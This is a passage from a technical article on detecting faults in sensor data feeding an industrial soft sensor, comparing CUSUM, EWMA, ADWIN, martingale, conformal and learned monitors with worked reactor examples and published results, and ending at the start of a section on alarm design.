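| 0.25 | 10 | 1,036 | 36.7 | 14.1 | 6.4 |

The common choice of $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ gives a false alarm every 465 readings on average. That may be acceptable for a factory that inspects one part an hour, but at one reading a second it means nearly eight false alarms an hour. With $k = 0.5$, raising the limit $h$ by one multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds only two readings to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. At $h = 12$ and one reading a second, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every six days and a delay of about 24 readings.

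Some software sets $h$ from an error probability instead. SAS's *XCHART Statement* gives $h = -\ln(\alpha/2)/\delta$ for a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1$, the limit is 5.3. This chart raises a false alarm about once every 630 readings, so $\alpha$ is not the probability that it will ever raise one. SAS warns that the actual error probabilities may differ from the specified ones and recommends checking the average run length.

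The average run length can also be misleading because, as Yang and colleagues point out, very different sets of run lengths can have the same average. For a CUSUM on unchanged data, run lengths follow roughly an exponential distribution, so with an average of 465, about one run in five ends in a false alarm within 100 readings.

### EWMA

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent readings more weight than old ones. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* gives the recursion, which starts at the target value:

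$$E_t = \lambda r_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = \mu_0.$$

The detector fires when $E_t$ is further from $\mu_0$ than

$$L\,\sigma_0\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}.$$

The term in square brackets makes the limits narrow at first, because the average has had little time to move after only a few readings. Rogue Wave, a software company, uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 2.7$ in its example. With these settings, the limit for the reactor's thermometer is 0.027 °C at the first reading and widens to 0.062 °C as more readings arrive.

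On the ten readings above, the EWMA signals at the ninth, where its value of 80.058 °C exceeds the limit of 80.057 °C. The EWMA and CUSUM charts have different false-alarm rates, so this result does not show that the EWMA is better. A small $\lambda$ is better for small lasting shifts, and a large one reacts faster to big jumps. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* has a table for choosing $\lambda$ and $L$ by average run length, again for independent and usually Gaussian data.

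### Noise needs its own chart

If a sensor's noise doubles but its mean stays the same, a CUSUM chart for the mean will fire more often, even though the positive and negative deviations largely cancel. Dividing every term of the CUSUM by two returns the noise to its normal level and halves the allowance $k$ and the limit $h$. With doubled noise, a chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ therefore behaves like one with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 2.5$ on normal data, which fires after 13.6 readings on average according to the SAS table.

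This seems fast, but the chart also raises a false alarm every eight minutes. At $h = 12$, false alarms are about six days apart. The equivalent chart then has $k = 0.25$ and $h = 6$, and takes 125 readings to raise an alarm. The alarm would also suggest a temperature shift when only the noise had changed.

A CUSUM for the variance is much faster. To derive it, compare how probable a reading is under the raised noise level $\sigma_1$ and under the normal level $\sigma_0$. If the noise is Gaussian, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

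$$\ln\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)} = -\ln\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} + \frac{z_t^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right).$$

For a doubling of the noise level, this is $-0.693 + 0.375\,z_t^2$, or $0.375\,(z_t^2 - 1.848)$. The constant factor can be absorbed into the limit, which leaves

$$V_t = \max(0,\; V_{t-1} + z_t^2 - 1.85).$$

The reference value is about 1.85 times the normal variance. At the normal noise level, $z_t^2$ averages 1, so the sum tends to fall by 0.85 per reading. At twice that level, $z_t^2$ averages 4, so the sum tends to rise by 2.15. With a limit of about 28, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about six days and a detection delay of about 15 readings, compared with 125 for the chart for the mean. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides free software that calculates run lengths for CUSUM and EWMA charts of either the mean or the variance.

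On the reactor, $z_t$ has to be a deviation from the expected reading. If the temperature changes over time, engineers should use the residuals of a time-series model, or the chart will count real changes as noise. Squaring also makes the chart sensitive to outliers. A single spike of six standard deviations adds 34 to the sum and sets off the alarm by itself, so engineers may want to cap how much each reading can add.

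Third, the soft sensor tolerates noise of up to 0.2 °C, but this chart will eventually fire at any steady noise level above 0.136 °C, where $z_t^2$ averages 1.85. Engineers can instead design the chart to distinguish an acceptable level of 0.15 °C from an unacceptable one of 0.2 °C. The same derivation then gives a reference value of 0.0296 °C², the variance at a noise level of 0.172 °C. But these levels are harder to tell apart. At 0.2 °C, each reading adds on average only about an eighth as much evidence as when the chart separates 0.1 °C from 0.2 °C, so detection takes several times as long.

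### ADWIN

The CUSUM and EWMA charts need a known normal mean and noise level. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent values that grows while they look stable. After each new value, it considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac1m = \frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}, \qquad n = n_0+n_1,$$

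it drops the older part and reports a change. To save memory, practical versions store summaries of groups of values and check only the splits between groups. The number of groups grows with the logarithm of the window length.

ADWIN has two guarantees for independent values between 0 and 1. If the mean has been constant throughout the window, the probability of dropping data at any step is at most $\delta$. If the window can be split into two parts whose underlying means differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least $1-\delta$. Both guarantees apply to a single step, so with $\delta = 0.002$ and one reading a second, the first allows up to 7.2 false alarms an hour on average. The bound is conservative, and the actual rate is usually lower.

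The sensor's range strongly affects sensitivity. In a window of 400 readings split in the middle, with $\delta = 0.002$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.26. If the range from 70 to 90 °C is scaled to 0 to 1, the averages of the two halves have to differ by 5.2 °C for a change to be detected. With a range from 79 to 81 °C, a difference of 0.52 °C is enough. Common implementations use a formula that includes the measured variance and is more sensitive when the values vary little.

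ADWIN detects changes in the mean, so monitoring noise requires giving it a measure of noise, such as the differences between successive readings used in Klymenko's software. A more serious limitation for an input monitor is that the new state becomes ADWIN's baseline once it has dropped the old data. It can report a change at 3 a.m. but not whether the data at 4 a.m. still meet the validated conditions.

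### Martingales and e-values

An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The ratio $f_1(z_t)/f_0(z_t)$ from the noise example qualifies, because its average under normal noise is exactly 1. Multiply the e-values of successive readings and call the product $M_t$. If each e-value has an expected value of exactly 1 given all earlier readings, $M_t$ is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current one. Ville's inequality then states that if $M_0 = 1$,

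$$P(M_t \ge C \text{ for some } t) \le \frac1C.$$

With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often it checks. This also holds if the expected values are below 1.

The drawback is a long delay when the change comes late. Under normal noise, the logarithm of this product falls by 0.318 per reading on average, reaching about −1,145 after an hour. If the noise then doubles, the logarithm rises by 0.807 per reading, and the product takes about 24 minutes to reach 100. A CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its running sum of logarithms fall below zero, but as a result it will eventually raise a false alarm.

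A monitor can also add up products that start at every possible time. If $e_t$ is the e-value of the latest reading, this sum follows the recursion

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,e_t, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

On unchanged data, the expected value of $R_t$ is at most $t$, so a detector that fires when $R_t$ reaches $C$ has an average run length of at least $C$ readings. At one reading a second, a threshold of 604,800 gives at most one false alarm a week on average. This guarantee does not require Gaussian noise, but it requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier readings. A ratio that assumes independent readings loses this property if the readings are autocorrelated.

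Conformal martingales compare each new observation with earlier ones, so they do not require the distribution of normal operating data to be specified. They assume only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Readings taken one second apart in a reactor whose conditions change slowly do not meet this assumption.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses martingales to detect a change and identify its cause. The data were camera images from a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxis along a runway. One monitor checked the images, and another checked the outputs of the vision model, which estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. Random noise, which represented a degraded sensor, should change the distribution of images but not of outputs, while a new airport should change both.

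Each monitor trains a neural network to tell whether two samples come from the same distribution. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than guess. Each correct answer multiplies the martingale by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the threshold of 100 takes at least 13 correct answers. The researchers ran each test 100 times and compared their method with a conformal martingale:

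| Change | Mean samples until alarm, Hindy and colleagues | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |
| None | No alarm | No alarm |

Both methods identified the right kind of change every time. The delay of 14.9 samples is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have recognised the noisy images almost without error. But the runs lasted at most 200 samples. The guarantee of at most 1% false alarms also applies to each monitor separately and only to exchangeable data. The diagnosis may be less clear for a soft sensor. Noise in the reactor's thermometer makes the quality estimate noisier, so both monitors could fire, which would indicate a new environment when the cause is a loose connector.

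### Autocorrelated readings

Positive autocorrelation makes deviations in the same direction follow one another, and a CUSUM adds them up even when the process has not changed. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, a rough calculation puts the time between false alarms for $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ at a few dozen readings instead of 465.

One correction replaces the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which also includes the covariances between readings at every time lag. If the correlation is $\rho$ at lag one and shrinks geometrically with lag, as assumed for the effective sample size, the long-run variance is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the ordinary variance. Yang and colleagues use this correction for sums over a moving window.

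Heinrichs combines a limit on the probability of a false alarm with a tolerance for small changes. The method smooths the measured quantity over time and raises an alarm only if it differs from the baseline by more than the tolerance plus a margin for random error. It was designed to monitor a model's accuracy, but Heinrichs notes that it could track any real-valued measure, including data quality. On the reactor, it could track the estimated noise level with a baseline of 0.1 °C and a tolerance of 0.1 °C, so it would ignore changes the soft sensor can handle. The limit covers the whole monitoring period but holds exactly only as the number of readings grows without bound. The theory also assumes that the quantity changes smoothly.

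Correcting only the threshold keeps false alarms down but makes the detector slower. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, therefore build the autocorrelation into the test. Their starting point is a CUSUM for independent data with mean 0 and variance 1, written for a shift of size $\mu_1$:

$$\text{LR}_n(\mu_1) = \max\{0, \text{LR}_{n-1}(\mu_1)\} + \mu_1(2x_n - \mu_1).$$

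The last term equals $2\mu_1(x_n - \mu_1/2)$, so the allowance is half the shift. An earlier algorithm, FOCuS, solves this recursion for every possible $\mu_1$ at once, so engineers do not have to choose a shift in advance. The number of curves it stores grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings.

The new version, AR(p)-FOCuS, models each deviation from the mean as a weighted sum of the previous $p$ deviations plus new noise. With $p = 1$, it works on the same kind of residuals as before, in which a lasting shift appears at full size only in the first residual after the change. At $\rho = 0.95$, the shift in that residual is 20 times as large as in each later one. AR(p)-FOCuS uses this pattern, which an ordinary detector run on the residuals does not use.

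Fan and colleagues set the threshold in simulations to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 readings. All the methods performed about equally when autocorrelation was weak, but AR(p)-FOCuS detected changes clearly faster than the others as autocorrelation grew stronger. When they estimated a strong autocorrelation from a short training period, however, AR(p)-FOCuS did worse than the version that ignores autocorrelation. Choosing too small a $p$ also hurt performance more than choosing too large a $p$.

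They then applied the methods to three recordings from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 readings. They estimated the model from 1,000 readings and allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million readings.

| Recording | Changes found, FOCuS | Changes found, AR(p)-FOCuS | Mean delay, FOCuS | Mean delay, AR(p)-FOCuS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
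| 3 | 1,340 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 |

The researchers measured each delay as the number of readings after the earlier of the two estimated start times, and they included only changes that both methods found. They had no independent record of true changes, so some of the extra detections could be false alarms caused by a poor model fit. The method tests only for changes in the mean, so it cannot replace a chart that monitors noise.

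TWIN, a method by Bastian and Kutta (2025), in *TWIN*, starts with $N$ training readings. After each new reading, it compares the last $\ell$ readings with the earliest ones, for every allowed $\ell$ up to half the data. With $S_j$ the sum of the first $j$ readings and $n$ the number so far, it fires if the largest value of

$$\frac{\left|\min(1,\ell/N)\,S_{\max(\ell,N)} - (S_n - S_{n-\ell})\right|}{\sqrt{\ell}\,\left[\sqrt{\ln(20+N/\ell)}+\sqrt{\ln(20+n/N)}\right]}$$

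exceeds a threshold based on the noise. Short windows find large changes quickly, and long ones find small changes. The logarithms allow for the many comparisons.

Bastian and Kutta set the false-alarm probability to 5% for the whole monitoring period. In one test, they trained on 100 independent Gaussian readings and monitored the next 2,000. The median detection delay was 96 to 98 readings for a shift of half a standard deviation and 315 to 332 for a shift half that size. A CUSUM with about the same false-alarm rate would detect the larger shift after about 65 readings on average, but only if engineers knew the normal mean, the noise level and the size of the shift exactly.

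TWIN's advantage over other methods that learn the mean from a training period is greatest when a change comes late. When the mean shifted by half a standard deviation after 1,600 readings, TWIN raised an alarm in every run, while five older methods of this kind did so in at most 8% of runs. When successive readings had a correlation of one third, TWIN's actual false-alarm probability was 5.6% after training on 100 readings and 9.0% after training on 50.

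On independent data with heavy-tailed noise, which produces many extreme values, the standard version raised false alarms in 98.7% of runs. An adaptive version that gives less weight to sudden large jumps reduced this to 1.8%. Once $\ell$ exceeds $N$, both versions include monitored readings in the comparison sample, so a slow drift can become part of the baseline.

### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method needs and how it performs. The delays come from tests with different changes and false-alarm settings, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

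| Method | What it needs in advance | What it stores | Example of delay | Effect of autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM for the mean | Normal mean, noise level, size of shift | Two sums | 10 readings for a shift of one standard deviation, at $h = 5$ | Many more false alarms |
| EWMA | Normal mean, noise level, weight | One average | 6 readings with the bias in the worked example | Many more false alarms |
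| CUSUM for the variance | Expected reading, normal and raised noise levels | One sum | 15 readings for doubled noise, at a limit of 28 | Needs residuals |
| ADWIN | Range of the values | Summaries of its window | Depends on range and variance | Guarantee no longer holds |
| Martingale of Hindy and colleagues | Reference samples | Samples, network, one product | 15 samples for noisy images | Guarantee no longer holds |
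| AR(p)-FOCuS | Long stretch of normal data | A few dozen curves or fewer | 1 to 6 readings on network data | Part of the model |
| TWIN | Training data without a change | All running totals | 96 to 98 readings for half a standard deviation | Mild if the training period is long enough |

A plant with a validated soft sensor already has the reference data to estimate the normal mean and noise level that CUSUM needs. For the reactor, a sensible start is one CUSUM for the mean and another for the variance, both applied to the residuals of a time-series model. If the autocorrelation is strong and there are enough normal data to estimate it, AR(p)-FOCuS can replace the CUSUM for the mean. As with window distances, engineers should set the limits from held-out recordings of normal operation, because the published run lengths apply only to independent Gaussian readings.

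## Monitors that use a trained model

A CUSUM chart tracks one channel, and PCA models only linear relations between channels. When many channels have nonlinear relations, engineers can train a model on normal data and monitor how poorly it fits new data. They can also monitor the internal values of the deployed soft sensor. Hodge and colleagues call a detector built into the deployed model a filter and a separate one a wrapper. A filter needs little extra computation, but its performance depends closely on the model it checks.

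### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. Engineers train it on normal data to make the reconstruction error small:

$$\text{error}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(x_j - \hat x_j)^2,$$

where $x_j$ is the reading of channel $j$, $\hat x_j$ its reconstruction and $K$ the number of channels. In operation, a large error means that the channels no longer fit together as they did in training. If all layers are linear, a well-trained autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA, and its error is the SPE divided by $K$. Nonlinear layers allow it to follow curves.

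Suppose a pump's power rises with the cube of its speed, and the plant runs it at 50% to 100% of full speed. The best straight line differs from this curve by up to 10 percentage points. A linear monitor that tolerates errors of that size accepts any power between 37% and 57% at three-quarters speed, where the correct value is 42%. An autoencoder that follows the curve could detect a deviation of a few points.

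Training requires clean normal data from every operating mode, but no examples of faults. If a noisy recording gets into the training data, the network learns to reconstruct noise. *Neural Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2017) reports that an autoencoder missed 30.1% of the samples from one process fault, and attributes the misses to this kind of overfitting. The autoencoder failed to detect another fault at all, while PCA's $T^2$ missed 39.1% of that fault's samples.

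The method assumes that the network reconstructs abnormal data badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this can be false. PCA perfectly reconstructs any point that lies along the directions it keeps, however far the point is from the training data, and the same proof covers linear autoencoders. In the earlier example with two flows, the point (+4, +4) had an SPE of zero, and (+400, +400) would too. $T^2$ detects such points, but reconstruction error alone does not.

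Networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, can do the same. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear there. When Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on artificial two-channel data, some regions far outside the data had a lower error than much of the normal data. When the data formed two separate clusters, the error was also low between them. In a plant that makes two grades, a state halfway between them could therefore pass as normal even though no batch has run there.

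They also trained an autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, and constructed an image that resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed normal image had an error of 8.47. The problem appeared in only some networks, depending partly on the random starting values. Bouman and Heskes did not test sensor data, but their advice applies there too: before relying on an autoencoder, one should search for abnormal inputs that it reconstructs well. Range checks on each sensor and a separate autoencoder for each grade would remove many of these inputs.

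### Forecast residuals

A trained forecasting model can replace the simple time-series model from the earlier sections. The data it predicts from determines what its residuals can reveal.

A model that predicts a channel from that channel's past values can learn complicated daily or batch cycles, so it can detect a value that is normal in general but wrong at that moment. However, its predictions also come to match lasting faults. If a thermometer sticks at 80.3 °C, the model soon predicts 80.3 °C and the residual disappears. A slow drift can go undetected in the same way.

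A model that predicts the reactor's temperature from the feed rate and the coolant does not have this weakness. It can reveal the 1 °C thermometer bias that the controller masks by adding coolant. Given the higher coolant flow, the model predicts 79 °C while the thermometer reads 80 °C, so the bias appears in the residual if the model is accurate enough. The model can be trained on normal recordings alone, but they must cover the full range of feed rates and coolant conditions. A faulty coolant meter would also produce a residual, and the alarm would wrongly identify the thermometer as faulty.

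### Distance in the deployed model's features

If the soft sensor is a neural network, its last hidden layer already condenses the inputs into a short list of numbers, called features. The monitor stores the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features $h$ for the reference data and computes the Mahalanobis distance of each new input:

$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

This is similar to Hotelling's $T^2$, but uses features instead of readings. It gives most weight to patterns that the soft sensor uses, and it needs no true values of product quality. But retraining the soft sensor changes its features, so engineers have to recompute $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and the threshold each time.

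The monitor also misses input changes that the soft sensor ignores. Suppose feed rate and coolant flow always rose and fell together in training, so the soft sensor learned to use only their sum. If the feed is later one standard deviation above its mean and the coolant one below, the sum is exactly average. SPE detects this state easily, but the soft sensor's features look normal even though the reactor is short of coolant and the estimate may be badly wrong.

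Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used images to demonstrate the problem. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance of its features. The AUROC, which is the probability that an abnormal input scores higher than a normal one, was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful features varied with the kind of abnormal image.

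The choice of reference data also matters. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, monitored 16 features of an image classifier with a control chart set to signal on 5% of normal images. Their reference data were the training images that the network had classified most confidently. With 2,000 such images per class, their recommended method signalled on 47% of new normal images and 91% of images from unknown classes. With 4,000 per class, the rates fell to 31% and 79%. The method signalled on most misclassified images, but also on 26% of correctly classified ones. The reference images were probably too clean to represent normal images, so a plant should use ordinary recordings that the soft sensor has not trained on.

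### Disagreement and uncertainty

Engineers can also train several soft sensors on the same data from different random starting values and monitor the standard deviation of their estimates. The estimates should be close together where training data are plentiful. They can spread apart in a new operating region, even if every reading is in range, because the training data no longer determine the answer there. This method requires laboratory values for training and several times the computation. Engineers can instead train a single network to output its own uncertainty.

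The size of the spread does not prove whether the inputs are unusual. It can be large even in normal operation, because product quality may be hard to predict. It can also be small for unusual inputs, since five networks that all learned to use the sum of feed and coolant can produce the same wrong estimate. Li and colleagues found that such ensembles do not solve the underlying problem.

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that artefacts in medical images do not always make a model less confident. Feature-based monitors were better at finding unusual images than confidence-based monitors, which were better at finding the model's mistakes. An input monitor is meant to find unusual inputs, so model confidence can supplement a check on the inputs but cannot replace it.

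### Setting a conformal threshold

None of these scores comes with a natural limit. Conformal prediction refines the earlier method of taking a high percentile of held-out normal scores as the threshold. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, sets out the procedure for control charts:

1. Compute the scores of $n$ normal windows that played no part in training.
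2. Choose the accepted false-alarm probability $\alpha$ per window.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. Raise an alarm if a new score is higher.

Suppose nine normal windows have these scores:

0.61, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.85, 0.92, 1.03, 1.18, 1.46

For $\alpha = 0.2$, the position is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so the threshold is 1.18. If the new window is also normal and all orders are equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens with 20% probability.

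Realistic values of $\alpha$ need much more data. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.001$ and notes that, with one sample every ten seconds, this gives a false alarm about every three hours. For the earlier target of one false alarm a week with five-minute windows, the procedure needs at least a week of normal data, and with only one week the threshold is the highest score from that week.

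*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) points out that the guarantee is also only an average over possible sets of calibration data. Calibrating on an unusually quiet week gives a threshold that is too low. Even with independent scores, about 5% of calibration sets give a threshold that produces more than three false alarms a week. A longer calibration recording reduces this risk.

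*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that the guarantee on the false-alarm rate comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. A random number generator used as the detector would also meet the guarantee, but it would flag faults no more often than it flagged normal data.

The ranking argument, like conformal martingales, requires exchangeable data, and sensor data are not exchangeable for two reasons. First, neighbouring readings are correlated, so false alarms come in clusters. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that conformal thresholds still work for many dependent processes, but with a weaker guarantee. Second, the plant changes over time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a robotics paper, lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons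 to recalibrate thresholds in long deployments.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give a bound that covers both cases. With equal weight on all past scores, it is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ measures how much swapping the newest score with the $i$-th old one changes the joint distribution of the scores. It is 0 for exchangeable scores and at most 1. After a complete change of conditions, every $d_i$ can be close to 1, and the bound then no longer limits the false-alarm rate.

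Their own method keeps adjusting the weights of past scores. With the forecasting model Chronos, its average false-positive rate on seven public collections of time series was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for a fixed conformal threshold. The researchers used the true labels to pick the best alarm level for both methods. Their method also adapts quickly to an abnormal state and then raises fewer alarms. This is a drawback for an input monitor, as it is with ADWIN, so engineers should keep the threshold fixed until someone has approved the new conditions.

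### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network that its developers have pretrained on many kinds of series. A plant can use it without training, which is attractive when it has few recordings of its own. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, compared three such models with smaller models fitted to normal data from each task:

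- C-MAPSS: recognise when a simulated jet engine is within 30 operating cycles of failure, from 21 sensors on 100 engines.
- MIMII: recognise faulty pumps from sound recordings, after training on 160 normal ones.
- BDG2: forecast the hourly electricity use of 12 building meters and detect artificial faults from the residuals.

The table gives the AUROC and the AUPRC. The AUPRC is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds, so it shows false alarms more clearly than the AUROC when faults are rare.

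| Task | Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Small convolutional autoencoder | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Jet engines | Isolation Forest, a method based on random trees | 0.952 | 0.887 |
| Jet engines | MOMENT, a foundation model | 0.731 | 0.308 |
| Pumps | One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data | 0.694 | 0.728 |
| Pumps | MOMENT | 0.550 | 0.589 |
| Meters | LightGBM, a decision-tree model | 0.704 | 0.164 |
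| Meters | Ridge regression | 0.685 | 0.155 |
| Meters | TimesFM, a foundation model | 0.724 | 0.158 |
| Meters | Chronos, a foundation model | 0.722 | 0.146 |

The foundation models did best only on the meter data, where TimesFM had the lowest forecast error and the highest AUROC, though LightGBM had a slightly higher AUPRC. With the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, the two foundation models flagged about 63% of the faulty readings, compared with 36% for LightGBM and 30% for ridge regression. But only about 4% of the foundation models' alarms were correct, compared with 6.5% for LightGBM and 7.4% for ridge regression.

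Results also varied by fault type. Spikes and drops were comparatively easy to detect. Chronos had the highest AUROC for gradual drift and level shifts, closely followed by TimesFM. For stuck values, flat lines, delayed responses and distorted seasonal patterns, every model had a low AUPRC. Each fault lasted only six hours. A building's true consumption may hardly change in that time, so a stuck meter's readings can stay close to the forecast.

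The test even favoured the forecasters in one respect, because Wen and Chen left the forecasts unchanged when they added the faults. In live operation, the stuck readings would enter the model's input and pull its forecasts towards the stuck value. A rule that counts identical readings is simpler and avoids this problem.

Wen and Chen also measured speed and memory use on the same graphics card. The small autoencoder took 0.29 milliseconds to process one window of engine data, and MOMENT took 13.4. The stored autoencoder was 13.8 kilobytes, and MOMENT was 138 megabytes. With batches of 16 windows, the autoencoder needed 2.6 megabytes of graphics memory, and MOMENT needed 691. Both are fast enough for one reading a second, but MOMENT may be too large for a small computer beside the machine.

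The study used small versions of MOMENT and Chronos and did not fine-tune any foundation model, so it does not show how well these models would perform after training on plant data. Martinez Gil and colleagues report better results for forecasting models. With their adaptive threshold, three foundation models reached an AUPRC of 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.27 for a convolutional network trained on normal data from each series. Both studies suggest that pretrained forecasters are worth testing, especially where normal data are scarce.

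### Ship motors whose normal temperature changed

In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2025) monitored forecast residuals on 45 electric motors from 15 ships. The recordings cover 162 motor-years, with one value a minute. For each motor, they trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict winding temperatures from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions. A version of CUSUM raises an alarm when the measured temperatures stay well above the predictions.

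On several ships, maintenance changed the cooling and the windings ran cooler. The residuals of one motor then settled around −7 °C instead of zero. If part of that motor overheated by 7 °C, its residual would be about zero and look normal. Less effective cooling would raise the residuals and cause false alarms.

Instead of retraining the model, Tveten and Stakkeland subtract a correction from the residual:

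$$\tilde e_t = e_t - b_t.$$

In one version, $b_t$ is a moving average of past residuals that leaves out the most recent ones. The omitted period should be longer than any overheating event, so that the correction does not absorb the fault. Another version resets the correction only after a separate CUSUM detects a lasting shift.

Real overheating is rare, so the researchers added 1,000 simulated hot spots that warmed by 0.62 °C a minute until the motor failed at 145 °C. The real shifts were all downward, so the researchers reversed them to simulate upward ones. They set the alarm thresholds to give five false alarms in the validation data, about one every 11 motor-years.

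| Shift in normal temperature | Correction | False alarms | Faults missed | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | None | 4 | 6.9% | 48 minutes |
| Down | Moving average | 4 | 3.0% | 56 minutes |
| Up | None | 189 | 6.4% | 49 minutes |
| Up | Moving average | 4 | 10.5% | 42 minutes |

A fixed limit of 130 °C missed no faults and raised at most one false alarm, but it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning. Tveten and Stakkeland note that setting the limit this low required detailed knowledge of past operation. They suggest using the learned monitor for early warnings alongside the fixed limit.

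The correction makes the monitor treat the new cooling as normal operation, although nobody has tested the soft sensor with the new cooling. It would also hide a lasting thermometer bias. An input monitor should therefore record $b_t$ and raise a separate alarm when $b_t$ exceeds a limit set during validation. Tveten and Stakkeland mention limits on the correction as a simple extension.

### Learned or classical

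A learned monitor suits the ship motors because their normal temperature depends on load, cooling and recent operation. Its residual can therefore reveal overheating long before the temperature itself is unusual. Learned monitors are also useful when dozens of channels are nonlinearly related, where PCA is too crude and a joint density would need too much data to estimate.

Classical monitors are easier to inspect. An engineer can recompute a CUSUM from a log of readings and explain why it fired. The CUSUM needs only a mean and a noise level, which a few hundred readings can provide if autocorrelation is weak. After an instrument is replaced, engineers can re-estimate both and repeat a short test. A retrained autoencoder needs a new threshold, new fault tests and another search for abnormal inputs that it reconstructs well. Where a plant must formally requalify its software after each change,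 these steps can take longer than the training. However, small networks do not always need huge amounts of data. The autoencoder in the jet-engine test, for example, trained on 512 windows at a time.

Engineers can compare a learned monitor with a classical one by running both on the same held-out normal recordings and setting their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. They then add faults just severe enough to bring the soft sensor to its allowed error. The learned monitor is worth keeping if it detects harmful faults that the classical one misses, or detects them early enough to help the operators. If maintenance or new feedstock changes normal operation every few months, engineers must also be able to requalify the monitor within that time.

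A CUSUM for the variance is probably enough to detect noise on the reactor's thermometer. A model that predicts the temperature from feed and coolant could still be worth using to detect a bias that the controller hides.

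## From detector signal to alarm and response

A detector signal means only that a statistic has crossed its threshold, but an operator needs to know whether to act and how. For example, a simple detector might compare each reading of the reactor's thermometer with its expected value and signal when they differ by more than 0.258 °C. At the normal noise level of 0.1 °C, 1% of readings cross this threshold, or 36 an hour. If every crossing sounded an alarm, the operators would soon ignore the alarms.

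Process plants have long had this problem with ordinary alarms. Adnan, Cheng and colleagues write in *A generalized delay-timer for alarm triggering* (2012) that most alarms in practice are false or a nuisance. The best-known standard for alarms is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Siemens (2021) calls the international standard IEC 62682 a sister document to ISA-18.2. An association of equipment users also publishes a guide, EEMUA 191.

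According to ISA's guidance on ISA-18.2, engineers review each proposed alarm and determine its set point, consequence, operator action and priority. Alarms from an input monitor need the same details. The message "Distribution shift detected, KS = 0.31" leaves out what the operator should do. A more useful message would be "Thermometer noise above limit: quality estimate may be off by more than 1 point, switch to the second thermometer and check the connector".

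### On-delay and voting

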